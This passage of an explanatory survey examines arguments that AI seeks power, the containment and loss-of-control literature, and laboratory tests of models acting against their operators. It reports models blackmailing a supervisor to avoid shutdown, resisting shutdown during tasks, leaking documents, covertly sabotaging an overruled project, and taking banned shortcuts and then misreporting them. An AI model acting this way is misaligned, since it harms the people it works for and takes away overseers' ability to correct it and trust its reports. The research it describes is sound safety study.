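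His remaining challenge is that avoiding shutdown is far from disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower other agents. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors, perhaps because it places some value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

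These objections weaken the theorem as an argument for catastrophe much more than they weaken the chess robot example, which doesn't depend on counting goals. The example requires only an agent that has an unfinished task and can prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finishing. How often real agents are in that position, and whether they then resist shutdown, depends on how people train and use them.

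### Is power-seeking inevitable in trained models?

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a version of the argument based on training. Developers train a model to achieve many different goals, such as writing an app or designing a drug, and gaining power helps with many of them. The model learns to seek power in general, either as an inherent tendency or through the way it reasons about each new task, and then does so in the real world at humanity's expense.

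Amodei thinks people have mistaken this "vague conceptual argument" for proof. The argument depends on how a model generalizes from a vast number of training environments, which has repeatedly surprised the people who build these systems. He also objects to what he calls a hidden assumption, that a model must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He says Anthropic's research shows that models are messier than this. They pick up a wide range of humanlike personas from the text they learn from, and later training is thought to select among these personas more than it gives the model a new goal. Later training can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out a method from the goal alone.

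Amodei rejects the claim that first principles show misalignment to be inevitable, or even probable. He still expects some of the strange behavior of models to be persistent and destructive, and he thinks it could come from many sources, including science fiction about AI rebellions. A model might seek power because it had picked up a power-hungry persona, without calculating that power would be useful. He runs a company that sells AI models, so he has an interest in the problem being solvable, although he also has access to evidence that most philosophers lack.

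The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the argument never assumed a single goal, and that the single-minded pursuit of resources is a conclusion Yudkowsky and others have argued for at length. He quotes Yudkowsky, who says he used an AI that wants only paperclips because it is easier to explain, and that a superintelligence wanting a hundred things would give the same results. Suppose an AI wants paperclips and staples, and each extra paperclip soon becomes almost worthless to it. It then puts its spare resources into staples, so more resources are still useful to it, and its behavior looks narrow even though it has more than one goal.

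That is a fair correction, but the argument still starts from a superintelligence that compares outcomes and picks the best. Amodei doubts that training has to produce such a system. Mowshowitz expects a sufficiently advanced AI to act more or less optimally as it loses its limitations, and he compares it to people who become extremely good at one activity. He also accepts that current AI systems are best understood as psychologically complex, in Amodei's phrase. So the two mostly disagree about much more capable systems, and neither gives a reason to expect an AI agent in use today to pursue power relentlessly.

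### An agent with a short task

Gallow describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Developing new technology or hoarding resources would be irrational because it would delay the milk. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has a less reassuring example, which the Future of Life Institute retells. A robot sent to fetch coffee disables its off-switch because it can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off.

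Both errands are short, but they differ in how much the extra step helps or hinders the task. Suppose the coffee robot cares only about the coffee, and there is a 2% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If disabling the switch would lower its chance of success by 5 percentage points, it should leave the switch alone. But if it overhears that someone is about to switch it off, disabling the switch becomes worthwhile. Laboratory tests of shutdown resistance often create this kind of conflict between finishing a task and being shut down. A robot that also cared about obeying its owner would need a stronger reason to disable the switch. Once the coffee is delivered, the robot has no remaining reason to avoid shutdown.

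The same reasoning applies to access. Suppose the dentist's billing agent has an hour to send out the month's invoices and again finds a file locked. It would benefit from the dentist's password, a map of the network, which might show where another copy is, and time on a faster computer, which might help it meet the deadline. But control of the practice's bank account for the next ten years wouldn't help it send this month's invoices, and trying to get that control would waste time and might lead the dentist to stop the agent.

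An agent can seek the same means for a short task as for a long-term goal, so how it later uses them is better evidence of which it is pursuing.

| What the agent seeks | Why it might help with a one-hour task | What would suggest a longer-term goal |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | They open a file that the task requires | The agent creates a spare account to use after the task |
| Information | It shows where the file is | The agent studies how its operators monitor it, although the task doesn't require this |
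| Computing time | The job finishes before the deadline | The agent sets up programs of its own to run after the job is done |
| Continued operation | Nobody interrupts the job | The agent resists shutdown after finishing, or copies itself elsewhere |

The signs in the last column are not proof, since an agent might leave a program running because it failed to clean up. The middle column does not guarantee safety either, since an agent with a stolen password may do a lot of damage in an hour.

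A short deadline does not always keep an agent's needs small either. Turner and colleagues mention a thought experiment by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine turns the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement in mathematics. The task has a clear end, but more computing power has no obvious point at which it stops being useful. Unlike sending invoices, a very hard task or one with a score that can always go higher gives an agent reasons to keep acquiring resources.

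Some tasks have no end. If the dentist asks an agent to keep the booking system online, shutting it down next year would interfere with the job as much as shutting it down today. The agent has a reason to keep its access and prepare for interruptions, even though nobody gave it an ambitious goal. Agents that work for weeks, or that carry notes from one job to the next, are closer to this situation than agents that start fresh every hour.

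Training could also produce a habit that persists when it is no longer useful. If an agent collects every password it can find during thousands of practice tasks, and this often raises its score, it may keep collecting them when a task doesn't require any. This is a modest version of the generalization Amodei describes, and it doesn't require the agent to have a long-term plan. An investigator who finds a collection of unused passwords after a break-in therefore can't conclude from the collection alone that the agent planned to use them.

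## How has cybersecurity research used these arguments?

Writers on superintelligence drew on computer security research before security researchers used their arguments. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) asked how to prevent a program from passing information to any program except the one that called it. For example, a dentist who uses an outside company's program to work out her patients' bills has to give it their records, and she wants to be certain that it won't send a copy to anyone else. Even an unintelligent program can be a threat, because whoever wrote it may be dishonest.

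Roman Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, applied Lampson's confinement problem to superintelligence. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines surpass people and civilization changes in ways no one can predict. The philosopher David Chalmers had already raised the question of how to leakproof it. Lampson's problem was to confine any program, but Yampolskiy hoped only for a more secure environment that might delay the harm while people benefited from the superintelligence. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he called secure long-term confinement unlikely. He also changed the adversary from a dishonest programmer to the program itself, and the stakes from the secrets of a dentist's patients to humanity's future.

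Later researchers have used the superintelligence arguments in three ways. Some build a threat model on them. Some borrow a term or a comparison from them as an analogy. Others cite superintelligence only as motivation for work that would be much the same without it.

### A proof that containment is impossible

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) makes the boldest claim about confinement, that the theory of computation rules out total containment. The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

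Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to predict whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program always predicted correctly. A programmer could then write a second program that runs the predictor on itself and does the opposite, stopping if the prediction is "runs forever" and running forever if the prediction is "stops". The prediction is wrong either way, so a perfect predictor cannot exist.

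Alfonseca and colleagues then show that a perfect detector of harmful programs would also solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program and input, and call the program T. Nobody knows whether T will stop.
2. Write a larger program that first runs T and then, if T stops, does something that harms people.
3. The larger program harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. A perfect harm detector, applied to the larger program, would therefore reveal whether T stops. No program can do that for every T, so no perfect harm detector exists.

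This kind of argument, called a reduction, turns a problem that nobody can solve into the problem at hand. The proof is correct, but it depends on a demanding definition of containment. A superintelligent machine counts as containable only if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". The strategy must therefore never let a harmful program through or block a harmless one.

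A guard that blocked every program would be easy to write and would never let harm through. A more useful guard could examine each program for up to an hour and allow only those it had shown to be harmless. Suppose a program runs T and then does something harmful. If T is an obvious endless loop, the guard allows the program, because the harmful part will never run. If T adds two and two and stops, the guard blocks the program. If the hour runs out first, the guard blocks the program even though it may be harmless. This guard doesn't contradict Turing, since it doesn't determine for every program whether it is harmful.

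The researchers reasonably reply that a guard this cautious might make the AI useless. Engineers can already prove that some programs are safe, such as those that schedule trains, but only for restricted kinds of program and input. People would want a superintelligence for problems like epidemics and poverty, where the input is the state of the world. The practical question is therefore how much useful work a cautious guard would block, which the theorem doesn't help answer.

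The proof also doesn't depend on the machine's intelligence. It assumes only that the machine can imitate any other computer program and has at least one way to harm people, so an ordinary laptop connected to dangerous equipment would qualify. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't start a nuclear war, and people use their phones anyway. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They may be right, but the theorem applies equally to phones, so the reason would have to be what a superintelligence could do.

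The proof also concerns predicting harm, not isolating a program. In step 2, running T harms nobody because T is an abstract machine with no contact with the world, so the proof relies on the assumption that a fully isolated program is harmless. Whether a real sandbox isolates a real program is an engineering question.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues have softened their claim about containing superintelligence. The abstract of their 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, called "such containment" impossible. By 2021 the wording had changed to "total containment", and a new passage allowed for approximate solutions with an arbitrarily small error rate.

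One of their examples has since shown that a particular case can be solved even when the general problem cannot. A busy beaver is a simple abstract machine that writes as many marks as any machine of its size can before it stops. No program can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2021 nobody knew whether the best known machine with five internal states, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, was a busy beaver. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that it was.

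### Recoverable failures and a fatal one

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) argue that superintelligence needs a stricter standard than ordinary security, where most teams don't expect perfect protection. When ordinary security fails, people lose money or privacy, or occasionally their lives, and the defenders can try again. The paper puts failures of narrow AI on the same level, but warns that a single failure of a superintelligent system could leave no chance to try again, so AI safety has to aim to stop every attack.

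Whether defenders can recover from a failure matters because small risks add up. Suppose a safeguard has a 99.9% chance of stopping each attack. Over 1,000 independent attacks, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. After a successful attack, a hospital would probably have to repair some damage, and would then improve its defenses. If the attack instead released an AI that destroyed humanity, nobody could make those improvements.

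Yampolskiy and Spellchecker go further and propose a "Fundamental Theorem of Security", which holds that every security system will eventually fail. They support it with a long list of precedents, including picked locks, hijacked planes and escapes from maximum-security prisons, but offer no proof. A system with a fixed chance of failing on each attempt to breach it would eventually fail if the attempts never ended. But "eventually" could mean next week or in a million years, which matters a lot to anyone deciding whether to rely on the system.

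Their argument also moves too quickly from general AI to superintelligent AI. They call a system narrow if it cannot switch to another domain without significant redesign. For example, Deep Blue, the chess computer, could not sort mail. Today's AI agents are not narrow by that standard, since the same model can send invoices and repair software. Yet people can usually repair the damage when one of these agents fails. A wide range of abilities doesn't make a failure fatal, because a fatal failure requires an AI that can overpower everyone who might respond, which is the sixth premise of the superintelligence argument.

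### Human attackers

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker thought the most dangerous AI would be one that somebody had deliberately made malevolent, because its designer could include every other kind of safety problem. Two years later, Yampolskiy was one of 26 people who wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), which covers only cases in which a person or organization uses or compromises an AI system to undermine somebody else's security. They left unintended harm to AI safety researchers and considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years.

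This made the attacker in the threat model a criminal, a terrorist or a government again, with motives that security teams already understood. AI let attackers do more with the same resources. A fraudster, for example, used to have to choose between sending one crude message to a million people and spending days researching a single victim. If AI does the research, the fraudster can send a million tailored messages. AI could also do particular tasks better than any human, and Brundage and colleagues expected it to be central to many security problems well before it outperformed people at everything.

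They did keep one idea from the older arguments. In their conclusion, they cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and warn of powerful future systems with a "just add your own goals" property. If intelligence and goals are independent, as in the orthogonality thesis, a criminal can supply the goal and let the machine work out the means, even if the machine isn't misaligned. But the thesis is only that such a machine is possible. Developers can train a model to refuse criminal requests, so how far a real system has this property depends on how well that training holds up.

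### The singularity and military agents

In *Super-forecasting the 'technological singularity' risks from artificial intelligence* (2022), Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues brought the singularity back into security research. They regard it as inevitable and suggest that continued use of AI in defense and security could eventually lead to it, but don't explain how.

Most of their forecasts are about more familiar problems. They expect attackers to use bots against people working from home, corrupt the data that defensive AI learns from, and target small companies that can't afford protection. Several forecasts are for 2021, although the journal published the paper in June 2022. None includes a probability, which superforecasters usually provide.

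Radanliev and colleagues' main design principle is that a computer system should keep working after an attacker has compromised part of it. This is good advice for a hospital, but it assumes that the damage is limited. A failure of the kind Yampolskiy and Spellchecker feared would leave nothing to keep working. For the singularity, Radanliev and colleagues suggest forming coalitions with like-minded superintelligences, which would require at least some superintelligences to share human aims. Whether any would is disputed. Almost none of the paper's forecasts depend on the singularity, so it serves as motivation.

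Dubber and Lazar (2025) make a much more specific argument in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, partly out of impatience with the superintelligence literature. They complain that AI safety researchers show that a disaster is conceivable without explaining how a misaligned system would turn its goals into large-scale damage. They argue that the danger comes from cyberspace and from abilities that AI already has, so it does not require superintelligence.

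Their scenario starts with governments. States already threaten one another's electricity, fuel and water supplies to gain leverage. A small state might also want a system that would strike back automatically if an enemy destroyed its government. Competition pushes states to deploy such agents before testing them properly. Then a deployment goes wrong, or an agent escapes during development, and copies of it spread through many networks. Unlike a rogue tank, the copies would not stop for lack of fuel or ammunition.

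Dubber and Lazar examine the seven stages in a standard model of a cyberattack and find AI tools that can do most of the work at every stage except the last, where the attacker carries out the mission. They had no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous cyberattack agent. In 2025 there was still no reliable way to direct a whole operation over a long period. That gap has probably narrowed now that agents can finish much longer software tasks, although an attack on a defended network is less predictable than those tasks.

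They keep the idea of loss of control and a little of instrumental convergence, but lower the stakes from extinction to catastrophe. An agent might discover that making copies of itself would help it survive, but its designers might equally build in this behavior, so the argument doesn't depend on convergence. A catastrophe here is an event that inflicts enormous losses but from which humanity could recover, with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami near the bottom of the scale.

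They criticize safety researchers for relying on a series of uncertain steps, but their own scenario has several steps too. States must build the agents, deploy them too early and lose control of them, and the agents must then survive and do enormous damage. The evidence is strongest on what AI tools can do and why states would want them. It is much weaker on how likely a state is to lose control of its agent, the step that separates their scenario from ordinary cyberwarfare.

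### Superintelligence in one field

Dubber and Lazar keep the idea of loss of control but drop superintelligence. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe a "cybersecurity superintelligence" that would outperform the best human experts at security work, but they leave out loss of control and don't claim that the system would have goals of its own.

Some cybersecurity research describes progress toward superintelligence through three systems. PentestGPT (2023) advised people as they carried out penetration tests, which are attacks made with a system owner's permission to find the system's weaknesses. CAI (2025) could run the tools without a person. G-CTR (2026) adds game theory. It calculates which routes an attacker and a defender should each favor given what the other might do, and puts the results into the agent's instructions. In 44 practice attacks, this raised the success rate from 20.0%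 to 42.9%.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that systems like G-CTR reason better than humans. But their experiment compared an AI agent that used game theory with one that didn't, so it doesn't show that either agent would beat a good human, even if game theory doubled the agent's score.

A single figure for speed is poor evidence of superiority across a whole field. Across 54 security puzzles, CAI was 11 times as fast as human experts in total, but about 88% of the human time went on three categories: reverse engineering, forensics and robotics. CAI was 799 times as fast on puzzles rated "very easy", but slower on the hardest ones, rated "insane", where it took 4 hours 47 minutes against the humans' 3 hours 5 minutes. Newer models may do better.

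The researchers are more cautious about autonomy than the paper's title suggests. They say that leaving decisions to the AI is still out of scope in real incident response, and they warn that organizations that mistake an automated tool for an autonomous one may reduce oversight when they most need it.

A cybersecurity superintelligence would have the advanced capability that Carlsmith's argument requires, but not necessarily the agentic planning or strategic awareness. The term "cybersecurity superintelligence" is therefore an analogy with Bostrom's superintelligence. It describes how well a system might attack or defend a network, not what the system would try to do.

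### Grades of loss of control

Lawmakers have adopted the phrase "loss of control" too, sometimes using it very broadly. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from September 2025, applies it to an AI system that behaves contrary to human instruction or operates beyond its intended scope, among other things. Read literally, this covers both a billing agent that deletes unpaid invoices against instructions and an AI system that takes over the world.

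Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates such cases by degree. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, reviewed 130 works and drew 12 concrete scenarios from them. It then compared the scenarios by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop once it has begun). The examples in the last column below are hypothetical.

| Apollo's grade | Definition | Example |
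|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, below the economic threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event | An agent deletes one dental practice's invoices |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering that is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost | An agent cuts off a region's electricity for weeks |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent and as severe as possible: humanity becomes extinct | A superintelligence kills everyone |

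The grades do not cover a case in which AI systems take power permanently but keep people alive. This outcome is not bounded, because people could never reverse it, and it is not strict, because humanity would not be extinct. It would still be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, and Carlsmith's argument is mainly about this outcome.

Apollo Research argues that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which at least one advanced AI system has, or could get, enough ability and access for a single trigger to cause a bounded or strict loss of control. The trigger could be misalignment or simply a malfunction. Apollo compares each later change in the system or its surroundings to another roll of the dice, and expects an eventual loss of control unless countermeasures succeed.

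This argument resembles Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's claim that every security system eventually fails. Neither rules out that safeguards will improve faster than the dangers grow, and the outcome depends on whether they do. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 63% over a century, but a risk that starts at 1% and halves every year never adds up to more than 2%.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, has proposed warning levels instead. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of major threats. An indicator is a sign that could in theory precede the threat, and an indication is documented evidence that the sign has appeared. They list seven indicators:

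- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preserving behavior
- unauthorized acquisition of resources
- goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues a goal that its developers did not intend
- drift, in which a system gradually loses its alignment while in use

Much of the list comes from the superintelligence arguments. Self-preservation and resource acquisition are among Bostrom's convergent instrumental goals, and scheming is close to the treacherous turn. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discuss Good's ultraintelligent machine and the orthogonality thesis, but they limit their study to current general-purpose systems, mainly language models and the agents built on them. Some of their evidence comes from experiments that treat a model as a potential insider threat.

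| Warning level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation, with no indicators anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, and measurable harm |
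| 5 | Control mechanisms have fundamentally failed, corrections do not work, and there is harm at scale |

The levels measure how much evidence of trouble there is, whereas Apollo's grades measure how bad the trouble is, so a case can rank high on one scale and low on the other. For example, the billing agent might take the dentist's password, lie about it and disable the program that would shut it down, and the practice might lose a week's income. That case would fit every part of the Level 4 description except widespread incidents, but it would still be only a deviation on Apollo's scale.

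The comparison with military intelligence has a more basic problem. Analysts know from past wars that armies usually gather near a border before they invade. Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so nobody knows which signs precede one, or how often those signs appear without a takeover following. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist. The levels are a sensible way to track incidents, but a rise from Level 2 to Level 3 would not show how much closer a catastrophe had come.

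### Which uses need the original premises?

One way to sort these works is to remove superhuman AI from each and see what is left.

| Work | Main use of the superintelligence arguments | What is left without superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy on confinement | Threat model | Lampson's problem of programs that leak data |
| Alfonseca and colleagues | Motivation | The whole proof, which applies to ordinary programs |
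| Yampolskiy and Spellchecker | Threat model | Recoverable failures, but not the single fatal one |
| Brundage and colleagues | Threat model, with humans as the attackers | Almost everything |
| Radanliev and colleagues | Motivation | Nearly all the forecasts |
| Dubber and Lazar | Threat model, with a state's agent out of control | The whole scenario |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | Analogy | The test results, but not the label |
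| Apollo Research | Threat model | Deviation and bounded loss of control |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Analogy with military warning, and motivation | The indicators and at least Levels 0 to 4 |

Only the fatal failure and strict loss of control clearly depend on the premise that AI could overpower humanity. Yampolskiy's case for confinement also depends on it if the purpose is to save humanity and not just to protect data.

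The remaining threat models still need evidence, each of a different kind. A rise in AI-assisted fraud would support Brundage and colleagues' threat model but would not show that states are about to lose control of military agents. A model that resists shutdown in a laboratory would count as an indication for Tkeshelashvili and colleagues but would be little help in predicting what criminals will do with the same model.

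## Do current models act against their operators in controlled tests?

Researchers test whether models will act against their operators by placing them in staged situations, such as a company about to replace its AI system. These experiments show that models can act against their operators, but they do not show that models often do so in ordinary use. Most of the evidence is against the behavior coming from a stable survival goal that the model would also pursue in other situations, although a few results from 2026 are hard to explain without something like a goal.

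### Blackmail and leaked documents

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) treated models as potential insider threats. The researchers gave each model a job at a fictional company and access to the company's email. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the test that drew the most attention. Claude 4 could work out from the emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

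In another test, each model had a goal that conflicted with its user's and a chance to leak sensitive documents. All 16 models leaked them at least occasionally, according to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research group. The rates ranged from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 6% for GPT-4o to 99% or 100% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models.

Anthropic's researchers also ran the blackmail test without the goal conflict, leaving only the threat of replacement. They gave the model no particular goal and told it that its replacement had exactly the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some models' responses expressed disbelief in the claim about the replacement, and the researchers could not tell whether the blackmail came from a desire to survive, bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

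The best-known criticism comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares these studies to 1970s attempts to teach apes language. The psychologist Herb Terrace had high hopes for a chimpanzee called Nim until he reviewed the recordings and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim's signs. Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers can likewise prompt bad behavior by writing a story that leads to it. They also compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to attack rivals on stage predicts little about how he behaves at home. Anthropic acknowledged in its supplementary material that the blackmail story closed off other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model.

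The comparison with an actor is less reassuring to a security team than it sounds. Unlike an actor, an agent has to guess from the text it receives whether it is in a fictional scenario, and if it mistakes a real situation for fiction, the threat goes to a real supervisor.

In Anthropic's later explanation, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that Claude 4 treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story might. They attribute this to its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat, with very little tool use, so the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the story was not named Claude.

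Kutasov and colleagues then tried to train the behavior away. Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22% of the time across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also gave the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations worked equally well, even though in these the user faced a dilemma and the AI only gave advice.

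Rates of harmful action on the original tests have fallen sharply. Kutasov and colleagues report 0% for Claude Opus 4.5. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and document scenarios with several models and found no harmful action in 48 runs. Only 24 of those runs tested blackmail, which is a small sample. If the true rate were 10%, there would still be no blackmail in 24 runs about 8% of the time.

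A low score can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost zero after training on scenarios that closely resembled the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. It may also have recognized the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in an evaluation. Recognizing the test therefore explains part of the low score, but about 93% of runs still involved no blackmail.

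### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research ran a simpler test without a dramatic storyline. Thirteen models solved a series of math problems, running a command to get each one. Partway through, the models received a message that running the command again would shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

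Palisade then told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance dropped to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when Palisade added that the instruction applied even if the task was unfinished, and to 2% when it added that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* instead reports that the strictest wording raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%. The figures probably differ because Palisade placed the instruction in different parts of the prompt. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited* notes that Palisade saw more resistance when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

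In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind looked for a simpler explanation. The models had been told to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, but not which instruction mattered more. The researchers rebuilt the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition.

| Condition | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately |
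|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over the task, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% failure rate looks worse than it is because DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including saving work or handing in the answers early. The model's written reasoning also suggests that it often took the warning for part of the puzzle. It raised this possibility in 33% of the failures without an advance instruction, and in 89% of the smaller number of failures with one. One of the researchers compares this to an escape room where a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game. Most players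 would assume that the real challenge was to get the key anyway.

The last row of the table is the most informative about goals. A model that valued its own survival would have as much reason to resist shutdown after the task as during it. Gemini did not resist after the task, like Russell's coffee robot, which has no reason to avoid shutdown once it has delivered the coffee.

DeepMind's clearer instructions also removed all resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. In a small replication by BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with one of Palisade's prompts (Palisade had found 23.4%) and in none of 100 runs with DeepMind's wording.

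Finding no shutdown resistance in 1,000 runs only rules out, with 95% confidence, a true rate above about 0.3%, so a company that ran a million similar tasks could still see up to about 3,000 cases. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and they found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than their own in the same environment. In February 2026, Palisade Research demonstrated shutdown resistance on a physical robot, and in simulated trials explicit instructions reduced the behavior but didn't eliminate it. An operator who writes "allow shutdown" in the prompt therefore can't be sure that wording will work.

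### Scoring instrumental goals

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He and colleagues, 2025) tests instrumental convergence more directly, using 76 prompts in six categories, including evading shutdown, hacking computer systems and deception. *Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals*, an unfinished personal write-up from May 2026, reported a repeat of the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

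With the benchmark's short standard prompt, which includes an instruction to carry out the task "without hesitation or qualification", 78.4% of responses counted as misaligned. The rate fell to 55.3% when the experimenter added instructions to ignore ethics and achieve the goal at all costs. With a different prompt, which cast the model as an executive assistant at a financial technology company, the rate was 39.5%, and it rose to 49.5% when a milder push toward long-term goals was added.

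The assistant prompt may have produced so much less misbehavior because it gave Gemini a more ordinary job, because Gemini treated the scenario as a possible test, or both. 42% of Gemini's responses to that prompt mentioned that it might be in a test or a hypothetical scenario, compared with less than 1% of its responses to the standard prompt.

The assistant prompt came from *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, by Hopman, Elstner and colleagues, which used it in more realistic settings where agents could gain resources or avoid replacement. Elstner reports rates near zero in those settings, except for 3% for Gemini 3 Pro in one of them. The benchmark produced a rate of 39.5% with similar prompts and closely related models, which suggests that its high scores depend heavily on its questions and grading. Those scores are therefore poor evidence that Gemini generally seeks power.

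### New scenarios for newer models

Because developers had trained newer models to avoid blackmail, Lynch and colleagues wrote new scenarios in 2026 and tested 14 recent models on them. In one, an agent at a fictional AI company works on a project to remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states. The agent has objected on ethical grounds, and the project leader has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference from the team in 11 of them. Ten of the other models never interfered covertly in a combined 200 runs, but many interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs and told the team.

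In another scenario, an agent finds that its company is about to publish a misleading safety result. Models rarely leaked to outsiders. Opus 4.7 did so in 3 of 20 runs, six models did so once each, and another six never did. These results look much better than those of the 2025 document test, but the scenarios are too different for a direct comparison.

Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios against particular models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the sabotage case. The failure rates therefore can't be used to rank the models. A low rate also doesn't show that a model is safe, because the researchers may not have found a scenario that would make it fail.

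Some results have worsened. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach a target through software or suppliers it relies on. The institute also found that all five frontier models in a set of hacking tests took banned shortcuts. When asked afterwards whether they had cheated, the models described the shortcuts as wrong in less than half of cases, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Blackmail has become rarer since developers began training against it, but breaking rules to complete a task has not shown the same decline, and it is the more obvious route to a security breach.

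### How common is this in ordinary use?

A laboratory rate describes how often a model misbehaves once it is in a particular situation. Estimating how often it misbehaves in practice also requires knowing how often that situation arises, and nobody has a good estimate of that. For example, if one job in 10,000 resembled a test, and a model misbehaved in 5% of those jobs, then one job in 200,000 would go wrong.

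Researchers usually find little scheming when they test models on realistic tasks. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and Ho, 2026), Gemini models did coding tasks in Google's real alignment research code, where they could weaken safeguards. They did not scheme unless the prompt gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to be more goal-directed or aware of their situation. Hopman and colleagues produced high rates of scheming with prompts designed to elicit it, but text taken from the prompts of commercial agents rarely had that effect.

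*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that broader simulations produced misbehavior in about 2–3% of scenarios, and up to 8% when the software running the simulation actively tried to provoke it. In one scenario, a model summarized a budget that recommended replacing the model. Removing a sentence about wiping its weights cut the sabotage rate from 6.2% to 0.2%. DeepMind attributes much of the misbehavior to role-play and excessive eagerness to reach a goal, and concludes that current Gemini models "do not appear to be coherently misaligned".

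Such tests could miss problems that appear only in long or unusual jobs. Reports from real use show that agents sometimes defy their users. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, documented nearly 700 cases between October 2025 and March 2026, according to TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions*. This count doesn't show how often agents defy users, because it leaves out the jobs they did without trouble.

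### Is there a stable goal behind the behavior?

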